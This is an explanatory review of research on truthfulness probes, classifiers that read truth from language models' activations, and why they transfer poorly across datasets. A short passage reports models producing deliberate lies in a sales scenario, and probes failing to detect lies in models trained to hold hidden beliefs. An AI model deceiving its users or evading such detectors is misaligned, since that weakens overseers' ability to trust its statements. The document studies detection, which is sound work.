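# Why truthfulness probes trained on one dataset fail on others, and when training on several datasets helps

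## What a truthfulness probe is and how its transfer is tested

A truthfulness probe is a small classifier that predicts whether a piece of text is true from a language model's internal activations, the vectors of numbers the model computes as it processes the text. To train a probe, researchers run labelled examples through the model, record the activations, and fit the probe to them, leaving the model unchanged. Language models produce false statements as fluently as true ones, so a detector based on activations that needs little compute would be useful.

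A probe's score on one dataset often does little to predict its score on another. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on activations from Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, using TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. The probe scored 0.924 on TruthfulQA questions outside its training data, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. On HaluEval, a benchmark of correct and invented answers, it scored 0.181, far worse than guessing. A second probe trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.992, so the activations did contain the relevant information.

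Researchers disagree about why probes fail on new datasets. Some think a model has a single direction for truth, which one dataset is too narrow to identify. Others think each kind of task has its own direction, or that probes mostly pick up the wording of their training data. A more recent view is that a model has many truth directions, some general and some narrow. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each experiment trained and scored.

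### Activations, layers and the last token

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token, called the token's activation or hidden state at that layer. Qwen 2.5 7B, which is used in several of the experiments, has 28 layers and vectors of 3,584 numbers. A fifty-token text therefore yields 1,400 vectors, and the researcher has to choose which to give to the probe.

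Most studies train the probe on the vector at the text's last token. These models process text from left to right, so only that vector can depend on the whole text. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for the relevant information by swapping vectors between runs. They gave a LLaMA-2 model the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, replaced one vector at a time with the matching vector from a run on the true statement about Toronto, and measured how far each swap pushed the model towards answering TRUE. Swaps had a strong effect at the city's name, at the statement's last word and full stop, and at the end of the prompt. Marks and Tegmark trained their probes on the vector at the full stop.

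Choosing which token to probe is harder when answers are long. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) let models answer freely, so the key word may come early in a sentence that continues after it. For Mistral-7b-instruct on trivia questions, a probe at the last generated token scored 0.71, while one at the last token of the answer itself (for example, "Hartford" in a sentence about Connecticut's capital) scored 0.85.

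Transfer also depends on the layer being probed, and in-domain scores can hide how much. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple affirmative statements were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. But in layers 4 to 10, the same probes almost always scored false statements above true ones when the statements were negated. This problem disappeared in the middle layers.

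### The two standard linear probes

Write h for the activation vector. Logistic regression learns a weight vector w, of the same length as h, and a single number b, and turns them into a probability:

p(true | h) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

To find w and b, give each training example a label y, which is +1 for true and −1 for false, and minimise

(1/N) Σ log(1 + e^(−yᵢ(w·hᵢ + b))) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

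*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) uses this form. An example adds almost nothing to the sum when the probe places it well on the correct side, and adds more the further it lies on the wrong side. The last term penalises large weights, because without it a probe with thousands of weights could fit a few hundred training examples by chance. The vector w is the truth direction, and the points where w·h + b = 0 form the flat boundary between "true" and "false".

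The other standard probe needs no optimisation at all. Take the average activation of the true examples, μ⁺, and of the false ones, μ⁻, and subtract:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The score of a new item is θ·h. Marks and Tegmark call this a mass-mean probe; others call it difference of means.

Difference of means and logistic regression can disagree even on clean data. Suppose activations had only two coordinates, with true statements averaging (1, 0) and false ones (−1, 0), and both kinds also varied widely along the diagonal (1, 1), perhaps because of their topic. The difference of means is (2, 0), which points along the truth axis. Logistic regression would find a direction close to (1, −1), because a negative weight on the second coordinate cancels the spread along the diagonal and so separates true from false statements better in this dataset. On a dataset where the second coordinate varies for some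 other reason, the negative weight only adds noise.

Marks and Tegmark give the mass-mean probe a similar optional correction, scoring items by θᵀΣ⁻¹h, where Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class. They apply it only to test items from the training dataset and use plain θ everywhere else. The gap between logistic regression and difference of means is often small. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) compared the two on medical questions in four writing styles and found averages of 0.721 for logistic regression and 0.724 for difference of means. The exception was clinical shorthand, the style that transferred worst, where difference of means did better on all four models.

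Some groups use small neural networks instead of linear probes. Azaria and Mitchell's early probe (2023) had three hidden layers, as does the main probe in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, M R and colleagues, 2026).

### AUROC, and why accuracy can mislead

The scores quoted so far are areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one.

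Suppose a probe gives three true items scores of 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3, and three false items scores of 0.9, −0.5 and −1.2. The true item scores higher in eight of the nine possible true-false pairs, the exception being 0.3 and 0.9. AUROC is the fraction of pairs in which the true item scores higher, so here it is 8/9, or about 0.89. If every score changed sign, the true item would score higher in only one pair, and AUROC would be about 0.11. The TruthfulQA probe similarly has an AUROC far below 0.5 on HaluEval, which means that it still separates true items from false ones but tends to score the false ones higher.

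Accuracy also depends on a threshold. With a cutoff at zero, the probe above labels five of the six items correctly. Suppose a second dataset has some feature, such as longer sentences, that adds 3 to every score. The ranking is the same, so AUROC is still 0.89, but all six scores are now above zero. The probe therefore labels every item true, and accuracy falls to one half.

A change in writing style can shift a real probe's scores while mostly preserving their ranking. Mishra and colleagues computed the best probe cutoff for Llama-3-8B-Instruct separately for each writing style, using the same held-out medical facts. The cutoff was 0.64 for textbook prose, 0.97 for patients' language, 1.00 for clinical notes and 0.04 for colloquial text. AUROC changed much less, falling from 0.81 on textbook prose to between 0.68 and 0.73 on the other three styles.

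Published accuracies therefore depend on how the cutoff was chosen. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) fix it at zero in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. Their probe trained only on TruthfulQA drops to near-chance accuracy on other datasets, and a misplaced cutoff could account for some of the drop. Marks and Tegmark subtract the mean activation from their data, which removes a uniform shift but requires a batch of unlabelled items from the new dataset. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) scores probes at a fixed cutoff of 0.5 and rival methods at their best cutoff, which if anything favours the rival methods.

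AUROC can also be misleading. In their transfer experiments, Orgad and colleagues report the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC. Under that rule, the 0.181 on HaluEval would appear as 0.819, and a reader would mistake a reversed probe for a good one.

### Four tests

Papers use "generalisation" for several different experiments. Here they are with the same three benchmarks as examples:

| Test | Training data | Scored on |
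|---|---|---|
| In-domain | TruthfulQA | unseen TruthfulQA questions |
| Transfer | TruthfulQA | SciQ |
| Joint training, included dataset | TruthfulQA, FEVER and SciQ | unseen SciQ questions |
| Left-out | TruthfulQA and FEVER | SciQ |

The reliability of an in-domain score depends on how the data is split into training and test sets. TruthfulQA has several answers to each question, so Cho and colleagues keep all the answers to a question on the same side of the split. Otherwise the test set could contain near-copies of training items.

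In a transfer test, the target dataset should not be used until the probe is scored on it, but practice varies. Bhandari and colleagues choose the layer using their training benchmark and keep it for every other benchmark. Orgad and colleagues choose the layer and token that work best on the target dataset, then train probes on the other datasets at that layer and token, which makes transfer somewhat easier.

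Joint training means fitting one probe on several datasets at once. Scoring it on a dataset from the mix shows whether a single direction can work for all of them, but not whether the probe would work on a dataset outside the mix. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), a probe for Llama-3.3-70B trained on one unusual kind of lying scored about 0.28 on more ordinary kinds of untruth, while a probe trained on all the datasets did well on each of them.

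The left-out test measures transfer by training a probe on every dataset but one, then scoring it on that one. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes a small version that Azaria and Mitchell ran in 2023, training on statements about five topics and testing on a sixth. A change of topic is a mild test when all the items are short true-or-false sentences. Leaving a whole type of task out of training, such as every summarisation dataset, makes the test stricter.

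Liu and colleagues ran both the strict and the mild versions of the test, changing only the training data. Their logistic regression probe averaged 69% accuracy on eight datasets when it was trained on no dataset of the test dataset's task type, 71% when training added the other datasets of that type, and 79% when it also included the test dataset's own training items. They call the last setting "in-domain", but by the definitions above it is joint training tested on an included dataset.

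### The truth of a statement and the correctness of an answer

A truthfulness probe may target either the truth of a statement that somebody else wrote or the correctness of the model's own answer to a question. Marks and Tegmark study the first, using only declarative sentences. By their definition, "What country is Paris in? France" has no truth value. Orgad and colleagues study the second. They ask a model questions, compare its answers with reference answers and label each one right or wrong. Each model then has its own dataset, because each makes different mistakes.

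A common hybrid falls between the two. Cho and colleagues probe question-and-answer text, but they feed the model answers from the benchmark, a procedure called teacher forcing. The label therefore applies to an answer the model did not produce.

A high score can mean different things depending on whether the answers come from a benchmark or from the model itself. The question alone can help a probe a lot in predicting whether the model's own answer is correct, but it doesn't help when a benchmark supplies one correct and one wrong answer to every question. In the Mistral-7b-instruct experiment on trivia, a probe at the end of the question, before the model had written any of its answer, already scored 0.76. Such a probe may be detecting how hard the question is for the model, which is useful for predicting errors but is different from recognising a false sentence.

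A model's own answers also have to be marked as right or wrong. Azizian and colleagues use another language model as the judge. Bhandari and colleagues use approximate string matching, which marks a request for clarification as a wrong answer. Their models make such requests far more often on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure people and things, than on trivia, so "wrong" means somewhat different things in the two datasets. One of their ordinary correct-or-incorrect probes, trained on trivia answers from the small model Gemma-2-2b-it, scored 0.77 on trivia and 0.54 on PopQA. So probes can transfer poorly on a model's own answers as well as on supplied text, although the marking may account for some of this drop.

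### The benchmarks that recur

- TruthfulQA has 817 questions on which people often hold false beliefs, with correct and incorrect answers to each.
- HaluEval pairs supported answers with invented ones, and its question-answering part comes with a passage of background text.
- SciQ consists of science exam questions with several answer choices.
- CommonsenseQA has multiple-choice questions about everyday matters, with plausible wrong options.
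- FEVER is a collection of claims to check against Wikipedia, with the labels supported, refuted or not enough information.
- TriviaQA contains trivia questions with short factual answers.
- Natural Questions contains general-knowledge questions that people typed into Google.
- GSM8K is a set of school mathematics word problems that take several steps to solve.
- The city statements of Marks and Tegmark follow one template, "The city of [city] is in [country]", with one true and one false version for each city. A companion set inserts "not".

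Two papers can report transfer to the same dataset after giving their models different text. Cho and colleagues describe HaluEval items as a question, a passage and an answer, whereas Bhandari and colleagues drop the passage and have the model answer from the question alone. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) likewise uses SciQ without its supporting passages and FEVER without the evidence sentences.

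## The case for one shared truth direction

The simplest explanation for poor transfer is that the training data is too limited. On this view, a language model computes whether a statement is true and encodes the result along one direction, whatever the statement is about. A probe trained on a single dataset misses this direction because many others separate that dataset's true and false statements equally well. For example, in a few hundred sentences about cities, truth may nearly coincide with how closely the city and country are associated in text, so a probe could track either one. If the dataset also included false sentences about closely associated pairs, a probe that tracked association would no longer fit the data.

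If there is one shared truth direction, a probe should sometimes work on a topic unrelated to its training data, and adding the right kind of training data should fix a probe that fails. Good evidence supports both predictions, though most of it comes from short factual sentences.

### Transfer between unrelated statements

Marks and Tegmark gave the first detailed evidence in 2023, using LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They kept their sentences simple enough that the models had very probably learned which were true. Besides the city statements, they used translations ("The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'"), comparisons of numbers written as words ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four") and, as a harder test, miscellaneous claims from other researchers' datasets.

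In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons were more than 95% accurate on the Spanish translations. The two kinds of sentence follow different templates and share almost no words, so it is hard to think of a surface cue that would work for both.

Those probes had trained on both "larger than" and "smaller than" sentences. A probe trained only on "larger than" sentences can succeed by detecting whether the first number is bigger. In "smaller than" sentences, a bigger first number makes the sentence false, so a probe trained on both kinds has to rely on something else. Adding the opposite sentences raised average accuracy on the other datasets, although most of them have nothing to do with numbers. Adding negated city statements to the plain ones also helped, but most of the gain was on other negated sentences.

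The activations contain something about truth beyond how plausible a text is. True sentences are usually more probable than false ones, so a probe could seem to detect truth when it detects only probability. Negation can reverse this relationship. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" the highest probability of any country, which would make the sentence false. Truth and log probability had a correlation of −0.89 across the negated Spanish translations, compared with +0.95 across the plain ones. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to separate likely from unlikely endings in text that makes no factual claim. These probes worked on the plain translations but did worse than chance on datasets where truth and probability are negatively correlated.

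The evidence for a shared direction was stronger in larger models. When Marks and Tegmark plotted the activations for number comparisons along the directions of greatest variation, the 7-billion-parameter model's activations were grouped by the words in the sentences, such as "eighty". In the 13-billion model, true sentences separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" sentences. In the 70-billion model, both kinds separated along the same direction. Later work on lie detection, a related task, also found a benefit from more capable models. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors, two of them activation probes, on 31 open-weight models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters. All four got better at detecting lies induced by the prompt as the models became more capable, although the activation probes did much worse on models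 trained to hold hidden beliefs.

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the models use the direction. They showed a model a Spanish translation, asked whether it was true, and added the probe's direction to the activations at the end of the sentence. They scaled the direction so that adding it would turn the average false statement into the average true one. They scored the effect from 0 (no change) to 1 (the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones). In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference-of-means direction from city statements and their negations scored 0.85. Subtracting it from true statements to make the model label them FALSE scored 0.97. The logistic regression direction scored 0.33 and 0.52, although logistic regression classified the same sentences about as well.

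This is good evidence that the direction affects the model's answers, but weaker evidence that it represents truth specifically. The direction trained on likely and unlikely text scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the same experiment, even though it classifies truth poorly. Marks and Tegmark suggest this happened because truth and probability nearly coincide for the plain Spanish translations. They also note that all their sentences are uncontroversial, so a direction for "commonly believed" would have produced the same results as one for "true".

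### Why probes failed on "not"

Azaria and Mitchell trained their probes almost entirely on affirmative sentences, and the probes did well on topics left out of training. Doubts about a shared direction began when Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these probes for LLaMA-30B and tested them on the same kinds of facts with a negation added, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

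Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes on negated statements from two topics, at three layers each. About half the negated statements were true, so guessing would score about 50%, and five of the six scores were below chance. At the fourth-last layer, probes trained on other topics scored 82.1% on ordinary science facts and 37.3% on negated ones. When Levinstein and Herrmann added the affirmative science facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated science facts rose only to 56.8%.

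They concluded that the probes had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not in other data. They compare this to an image classifier trained on cows in grass and camels in sand, which may label a cow on a beach as a camel. The candidate features they list include "true and contains no negation" and "true and commonly believed".

They also raise a more general objection. Researchers can only label statements whose truth they already know, so they cannot include the disputed or unknown cases that would separate truth from "accepted by scientists" or "easy to verify". Adding datasets can rule out some of these alternatives but never all, so the objection still applies to probes trained on many datasets. No experiment on a shared truth direction has really answered it, though the narrower problem of negation has a better answer.

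### A general direction and a polarity direction

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure without giving up the idea of a general truth direction. They collected statements on six topics, negated them all, and approximated each activation as

a = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average activation for the dataset, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector t_G is the general truth direction, which points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The vector t_P is the polarity-sensitive direction. True affirmative statements lie further along it than false ones, but negation reverses this order, so among negated statements the false ones lie further along.

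Setting p to +1 and then −1 gives

affirmative: a = μ + τ(t_G + t_P)

negated: a = μ + τ(t_G − t_P)

In affirmative statements, the two vectors always appear as a sum. A difference-of-means probe trained on such statements therefore points along t_G + t_P, and no amount of affirmative data will separate the two. If we apply this probe to negated statements, the average true score minus the average false score is

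2(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = 2(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²)

The probe transfers to negated statements if t_G is longer than t_P, fails to separate true from false if the two are equally long, and scores false statements above true ones if t_P is longer. For example, let t_G be (1, 0) and t_P be (0, 2), so that the probe is their sum, (1, 2), and ignore μ. True affirmative statements lie at (1, 2) and score 5, while false ones score −5. But true negated statements lie at (1, −2) and score −3, while false ones score 3.

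Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements solves the problem. If a share q of the training statements is negated, the difference of means points along t_G + (1 − 2q)t_P, so t_P cancels when q is one half. Imbalance may also explain why Levinstein and Herrmann's extra negations helped so little. Their training data had 550 negated statements and about 16,000 affirmative ones, so q was roughly 3%. At that share, almost all of t_P remains in the difference of means. The formula doesn't strictly cover the small neural networks they used, but the imbalance makes their result less surprising.

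Bürger and colleagues estimated the two vectors by least squares in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, leaving out one topic at a time. On the left-out topic, t_G classified both affirmative and negated statements well. The polarity direction classified affirmative statements well but got nearly every negated one wrong, as the formula predicts. They found the same structure in Gemma-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and the base version of Llama-3-8B.

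They also built a classifier that scores statements along t_G and adjusts for polarity and length. On topics left out of training, it was 93.9% accurate, while ordinary logistic regression trained on the same balanced data reached 94.5%, so balanced training data was enough for new topics. The new classifier did better on unfamiliar kinds of text. On statements joined by "and" or "or", which were absent from training, it was 75.1% accurate, compared with 70.2% for logistic regression.

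The gap was larger on lies the model itself generated. In one scenario, a buyer asks an estate agent about pests in a house, and the agent has a sales target and knows about hidden termites. The classifier was 95% accurate on the model's replies to such scenarios, against 79% for logistic regression. The final version of *Truth is Universal* gives the classifier's accuracy as 94%. Either figure is impressive for a probe trained on simple factual statements, but the test had only 49 clear lies and 55 clear truths, and each reply stopped after its first sentence. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that probes transferred well between short conversations that end on a lie, but poorly to longer ones where the lie comes earlier.

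After Bürger and colleagues removed both t_G and t_P from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false city statements. They infer that each topic has its own features that correlate with truth, and recommend using equal numbers of statements from each topic to reduce these features' influence on the general direction. The result fits the view that narrow data misleads probes, but it also means that the shared direction is only part of what a probe can find.

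### How layer and model affect negation

Bürger and colleagues worked only at layer 12 of 32. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* repeated the analysis across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that the balance between the two directions changes. At layer 7, the polarity direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%. In later layers, the general direction accounted for the larger share and the polarity direction's share shrank.

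This explains the reversed rankings of negated statements in layers 4 to 10, where the polarity vector is longer and so the difference in squared lengths is negative. It also matches what Marks and Tegmark saw in LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, the direction from false to true for city statements was opposite to the direction for their negations. The two directions later became perpendicular and finally lined up. *Testing the Limits* therefore treats the two-dimensional picture as a transitional stage in the model's processing that happens to be visible at layer 12.

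For simple facts, a single direction works for both affirmative and negated statements in layers that are deep enough, which supports the case for one shared direction. But depth cannot fully explain why probes fail on negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann probed only the last nine layers of LLaMA-30B, and their probes still did worse than chance on most of the negated sets.

The model seems to matter too. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the failure on negation comes from weaker models, whatever the kind of probe. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about each of Bürger's six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes transferred on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in its instruction-tuned version. From the chat version of Llama-2-13B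 upwards, the kind of probe made little difference.

The trend is clear, but the standard for success was low, since any AUROC above 0.5 counted. The choice of layer may also have affected the middle of the range. Bao and colleagues probed Llama-3.1-8B at about layer 12, where the general and polarity directions are about equally strong and transfer to negation could either succeed or fail. A deeper layer might have given a better result.

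To check that probes don't find a "truth direction" in just any set of vectors, they also gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and trained probes on its activations for statements about animals. AUROC on unseen statements from the same set was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for all four probes when the model had its real weights. The separation therefore comes from what the model learned in training.

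### Joint training on 41 datasets

Short factual sentences are a small part of what people want to check. Liu and colleagues asked whether one boundary between true and false could also cover questions, summaries and stories. They assembled 49 datasets in 17 types of task, including sentiment analysis, reading comprehension and paraphrase detection. Each item is a text that ends in a correct or incorrect answer. For multiple-choice questions, they used one of the wrong options as the incorrect answer. For most tasks with only a correct answer, they had GPT-4 write a convincing false one. "True" is used broadly here. For a film review, it means that the label "positive" or "negative" is right.

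The training data came from 41 datasets covering 14 types of task. The eight test datasets covered the other three types: short-answer questions, news summaries and sentence completions.

Liu and colleagues also gave their probe a broader input than most. LLaMA-2-7b-chat has 1,024 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, with 32 in each layer. They first trained a small probe on every head, then kept the heads that worked best on each training dataset, usually one or two per dataset. They trained the final probe on the combined outputs of these heads, joined into one long vector. It beat probes trained on ordinary layer activations by at least three points, but the combined input makes the result harder to compare with the work on plain statements. A single flat boundary in the combined space may draw on different signals from different layers, so it doesn't show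 that any one layer has a single truth direction.

The table gives accuracies for this model in percent. The last two columns use the same eight test datasets.

| Method | TruthfulQA training, unseen TruthfulQA questions | TruthfulQA training, eight other datasets | Joint training, eight unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression probe | 82.3 | 54.4 | 69.2 |
| Difference-of-means probe | 77.1 | 50.7 | 70.5 |
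| Finetuning the whole model | 79.5 | 56.5 | 77.7 |
| Asking the model | 63.0 | 63.3 | 64.8 |

After training on TruthfulQA alone, both probes did worse on the other datasets than asking the model whether the answer was correct, but they did better than asking after joint training on several datasets.

The finetuning results may be the best evidence that narrow data is the problem. Finetuning adjusts all the model's weights, so it can learn far more complicated rules than a linear probe. The finetuned model still fell to 56.5% outside TruthfulQA when trained only on TruthfulQA, but reached 77.7% when trained on many tasks. The simplicity of linear probes therefore cannot be the main reason for the drop, although it may explain why they gain less from joint training.

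Adding training datasets helped much more than adding examples from each one. As Liu and colleagues increased the number of training tasks from one to 14, average accuracy on the unseen tasks generally rose. But with 41 datasets, cutting the training data from 800 examples per dataset to ten (410 in total) made little difference. This pattern makes more sense if each dataset has misleading features of its own and a new dataset helps to cancel them. If the problem were noise in the estimate of the direction, more examples of the same kind should have helped.

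Liu and colleagues then applied their probes to the finetuned model without retraining them. Accuracy rose to 75.2% for logistic regression and 74.5% for difference of means. Finetuning apparently made true and false answers easier to separate along directions the original model already had.

An average of 70% is modest when guessing scores 50%, and accuracy varies widely between datasets. The difference-of-means probe scored 82.6% on SciQ but only 58.5% on Natural Questions and 59.5% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings. Part of the gain from joint training could also come from scores being better centered around the fixed cutoff rather than from a better direction. Later held-out tests on other benchmarks have been less encouraging.

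The training and test tasks also overlap somewhat. The training mix includes versions of two test datasets, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, with the answers rewritten as full sentences. But this doesn't seem to have inflated the average. Without those two datasets, the difference-of-means probe would average 72.2% and asking the model would average 65.2%.

More seriously, the probe's advantage nearly disappeared in a larger chat model. On LLaMA-2-13B-chat, the best probe scored 73.9% and prompting the model directly scored 72.7%, although the gap was much wider for Mistral-7B, a base model. A probe might still be useful where a model's answers are untrustworthy, but this experiment doesn't test that. The 13B result is evidence of a fairly general signal about correctness, but only weak evidence that the signal contains information missing from the model's answers.

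### From plain statements to exam questions

Bürger and colleagues tested transfer between kinds of statement, and Liu and colleagues trained on a wide mix of tasks. In a more demanding test, Bao and colleagues trained probes on plain affirmative and negated statements, then tested them on question answering in Llama-3.1-8B. They used questions from TriviaQA and MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. They supplied one correct and one incorrect answer to each MMLU question and sampled 20 of the model's own answers to each TriviaQA question.

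The probes performed better than chance on both benchmarks, and generally improved when the prompt included a few worked examples. On MMLU, two correct examples followed by three incorrect ones worked about as well as five correct ones, so the probes were responding to the final answer rather than the general accuracy of the text. They also transferred to questions about a supplied passage and to news summaries, where an answer can match the supplied text and still be factually false.

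In most cases, probes trained on MMLU itself had a lower AUROC on unseen MMLU questions than the probes trained on plain statements. This may be because exam questions are often too hard for the model. When the model doesn't know the answer, its activations cannot match the label, and the probe learns from noise. Simple facts that the model knows would then be better training data, even for a test on exam questions. If that holds more widely, the best training set for a probe may not be the one most similar to the data it will be used on.

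Bao and colleagues also used a probe to filter the model's TriviaQA answers, 55.3% of which were right. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were right. These figures imply that only about a fifth of the rejected answers were right, but also that the probe accepted nearly two thirds of the wrong answers. A rejection was therefore more informative than an acceptance. The direction learned from plain statements carries over to the model's own answers, but at this cutoff it would be a weak safeguard.

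### Why a model might learn a truth direction

Language models learn by predicting the next token, an objective that does not explicitly include truth. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest that truth is useful for prediction because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. For example, a text that calls the Moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to also call the Earth flat. They found a similar pattern in news articles labeled for whether each event really happened. Two events in the same article were both certainly false about twice as often as expected by chance.

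To see whether this pattern is enough to produce a truth direction, they trained very small transformers on sequences of four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute. With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that can tell from the first pair which kind of sequence it is reading will predict the last token better. When there are many possible attributes, the average saving approaches

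H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

This is largest when half the sequences are true, and it is above zero as long as some are true and some are false.

The simplest version of their model detects truth by a kind of subtraction. Write g(x) for the correct attribute of subject x, and g⁻¹(y) for the subject that attribute y belongs to. Let e(x) be the vector that represents x as an input, and u(y) the vector that raises the probability of y as an output. After the model reads x and y, its activation includes a multiple of

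−α₁e(x) + α₂e(g⁻¹(y)) + β₁u(g(x)) − β₂u(y)

where all four coefficients are positive. If y is the correct attribute, then g⁻¹(y) is x and g(x) is y, so the terms partly cancel and the sum is shorter. The model next applies layer normalisation, which rescales each activation to a standard length. When the sum is short, this step enlarges everything else in the vector. As a result, a flat boundary can separate true from false, and the model's next prediction is more confident after a true statement. Without the normalisation step, Ravfogel and colleagues prove that no such boundary exists in this model.

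The model learned the facts well before it developed a truth direction. In a version where 99% of sequences were true, it memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 training batches, but truth became linearly readable only after around 7,500 batches, and the change was quite sudden. Small transformers trained on English sentences went through the same two stages.

Ravfogel and colleagues also found signs of this behaviour in Llama-3-8B. The correct final word of a statement was about 4.6 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Shifting the activations in the direction from the average false statement to the average true one tended to raise the probability again. We would expect both results if Llama uses a truth signal from earlier sentences to predict later ones, but they don't show that it computes the signal in the same way as the small model.

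The theory gives a plausible reason for a model to share one truth signal across topics, since a falsehood about the Moon helps predict what a text will say next about the Earth. But Ravfogel and colleagues didn't test this sharing. They trained each English-language model on a single relation, such as the languages people speak or the places they were born, and left transfer between relations to future work. Their mechanism also compares a stated attribute with a memorised one, so it could produce a common direction for recalled facts, but it gives no particular reason to expect the same direction for arithmetic or for the accuracy of a summary.

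## The case that each task has its own truth direction

A model usually gets a trivia question wrong because it failed to recall a fact, but it may get a mathematics problem wrong because of one bad step in an otherwise sound method. Some researchers think that a model represents these failures differently, so a probe trained on trivia answers finds a real signal of correctness, but one that exists only for trivia and similar tasks. On this view, more varied training data cannot uncover a shared direction, because the model has none.

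If each task has its own truth direction, probes should transfer better between similar tasks, and probes trained on dissimilar tasks should point in different directions. Several experiments have found both. Most of them use the model's own answers, whereas much of the evidence for a shared direction comes from short statements the model didn't write.

### What transfers beyond the model's confidence

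Orgad and colleagues (ICLR 2025) trained a probe on each of ten datasets and tested it on the other nine. The datasets include TriviaQA; HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts; and MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The study used four models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7b and Llama3-8b.

Most of the raw transfer scores were above 0.5, but such scores don't by themselves show even modest success. Orgad and colleagues flip any AUROC below 0.5, so even a probe that ranks answers at random will usually score a little above 0.5.

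Orgad and colleagues also checked whether the probes added anything beyond the model's logits, the scores it gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. Answers made of high-scoring tokens are more often right, so logits give a crude measure of confidence that needs no training data. The researchers subtracted the AUROC of this measure from the AUROC of each transferred probe. For example, if a probe scored 0.70 on a new dataset and the logits scored 0.68, the difference would be 0.02. After the subtraction, most datasets showed little or no transfer.

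Within a single dataset, the probes clearly detected information that the model's output doesn't show. For each TriviaQA question, the researchers sampled 30 answers and kept the one that a probe trained on TriviaQA rated highest. Overall accuracy rose slightly, but it rose a lot on questions where the model had no tendency to give the right answer, including some where it gave the same wrong answer almost every time. So the activations contain information about correctness beyond the model's apparent confidence, but a probe trained on one dataset mostly fails to detect it in another.

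The exceptions were mainly between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts or using common sense. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models have many "skill-specific" ways of encoding truthfulness and no universal one. They could not explain why transfer between TriviaQA and mathematics questions was much better in one direction than the other.

Subtracting the logit score helps decide whether a probe is worth using, since a probe that only reproduces the model's confidence adds little. It is less suitable for deciding whether a shared direction exists. If a model had such a direction and used it when generating text, the signal would also appear in the logits, and the subtraction would remove it. The result therefore shows that most of what transfers is also visible in the output, which is compatible with a shared direction for confidence or even for truth.

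### Seven datasets compared pair by pair

Azizian and colleagues looked for a geometric reason for the failures. They used seven datasets: Natural Questions and SimpleQA (general knowledge), TriviaQA and SQuAD (which they class as reading comprehension), BioASQ (biology), SVAMP (simple arithmetic) and GSM8K. They trained logistic regression probes on the answers of three instruction-tuned models, Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi 4 Mini. For each model, they tried the last layer and the layer three quarters of the way up, and the token that ends the answer and the token before it. The overall pattern was similar in every combination.

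Probes trained on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA worked on one another's datasets. Probes transferred poorly to and from the biology and mathematics datasets, and in most other pairs they also did much worse than a probe trained on the target dataset itself. Training on six datasets at once did not fix the poor transfer to the seventh.

To compare two probes, Azizian and colleagues computed the cosine similarity of their weight vectors:

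cos(w₁, w₂) = w₁·w₂ / (‖w₁‖ ‖w₂‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. For Qwen, most pairs were below 0.5, but TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which transfer well to each other, were above 0.7. Across all pairs, the correlation between cosine similarity and transfer was 0.59.

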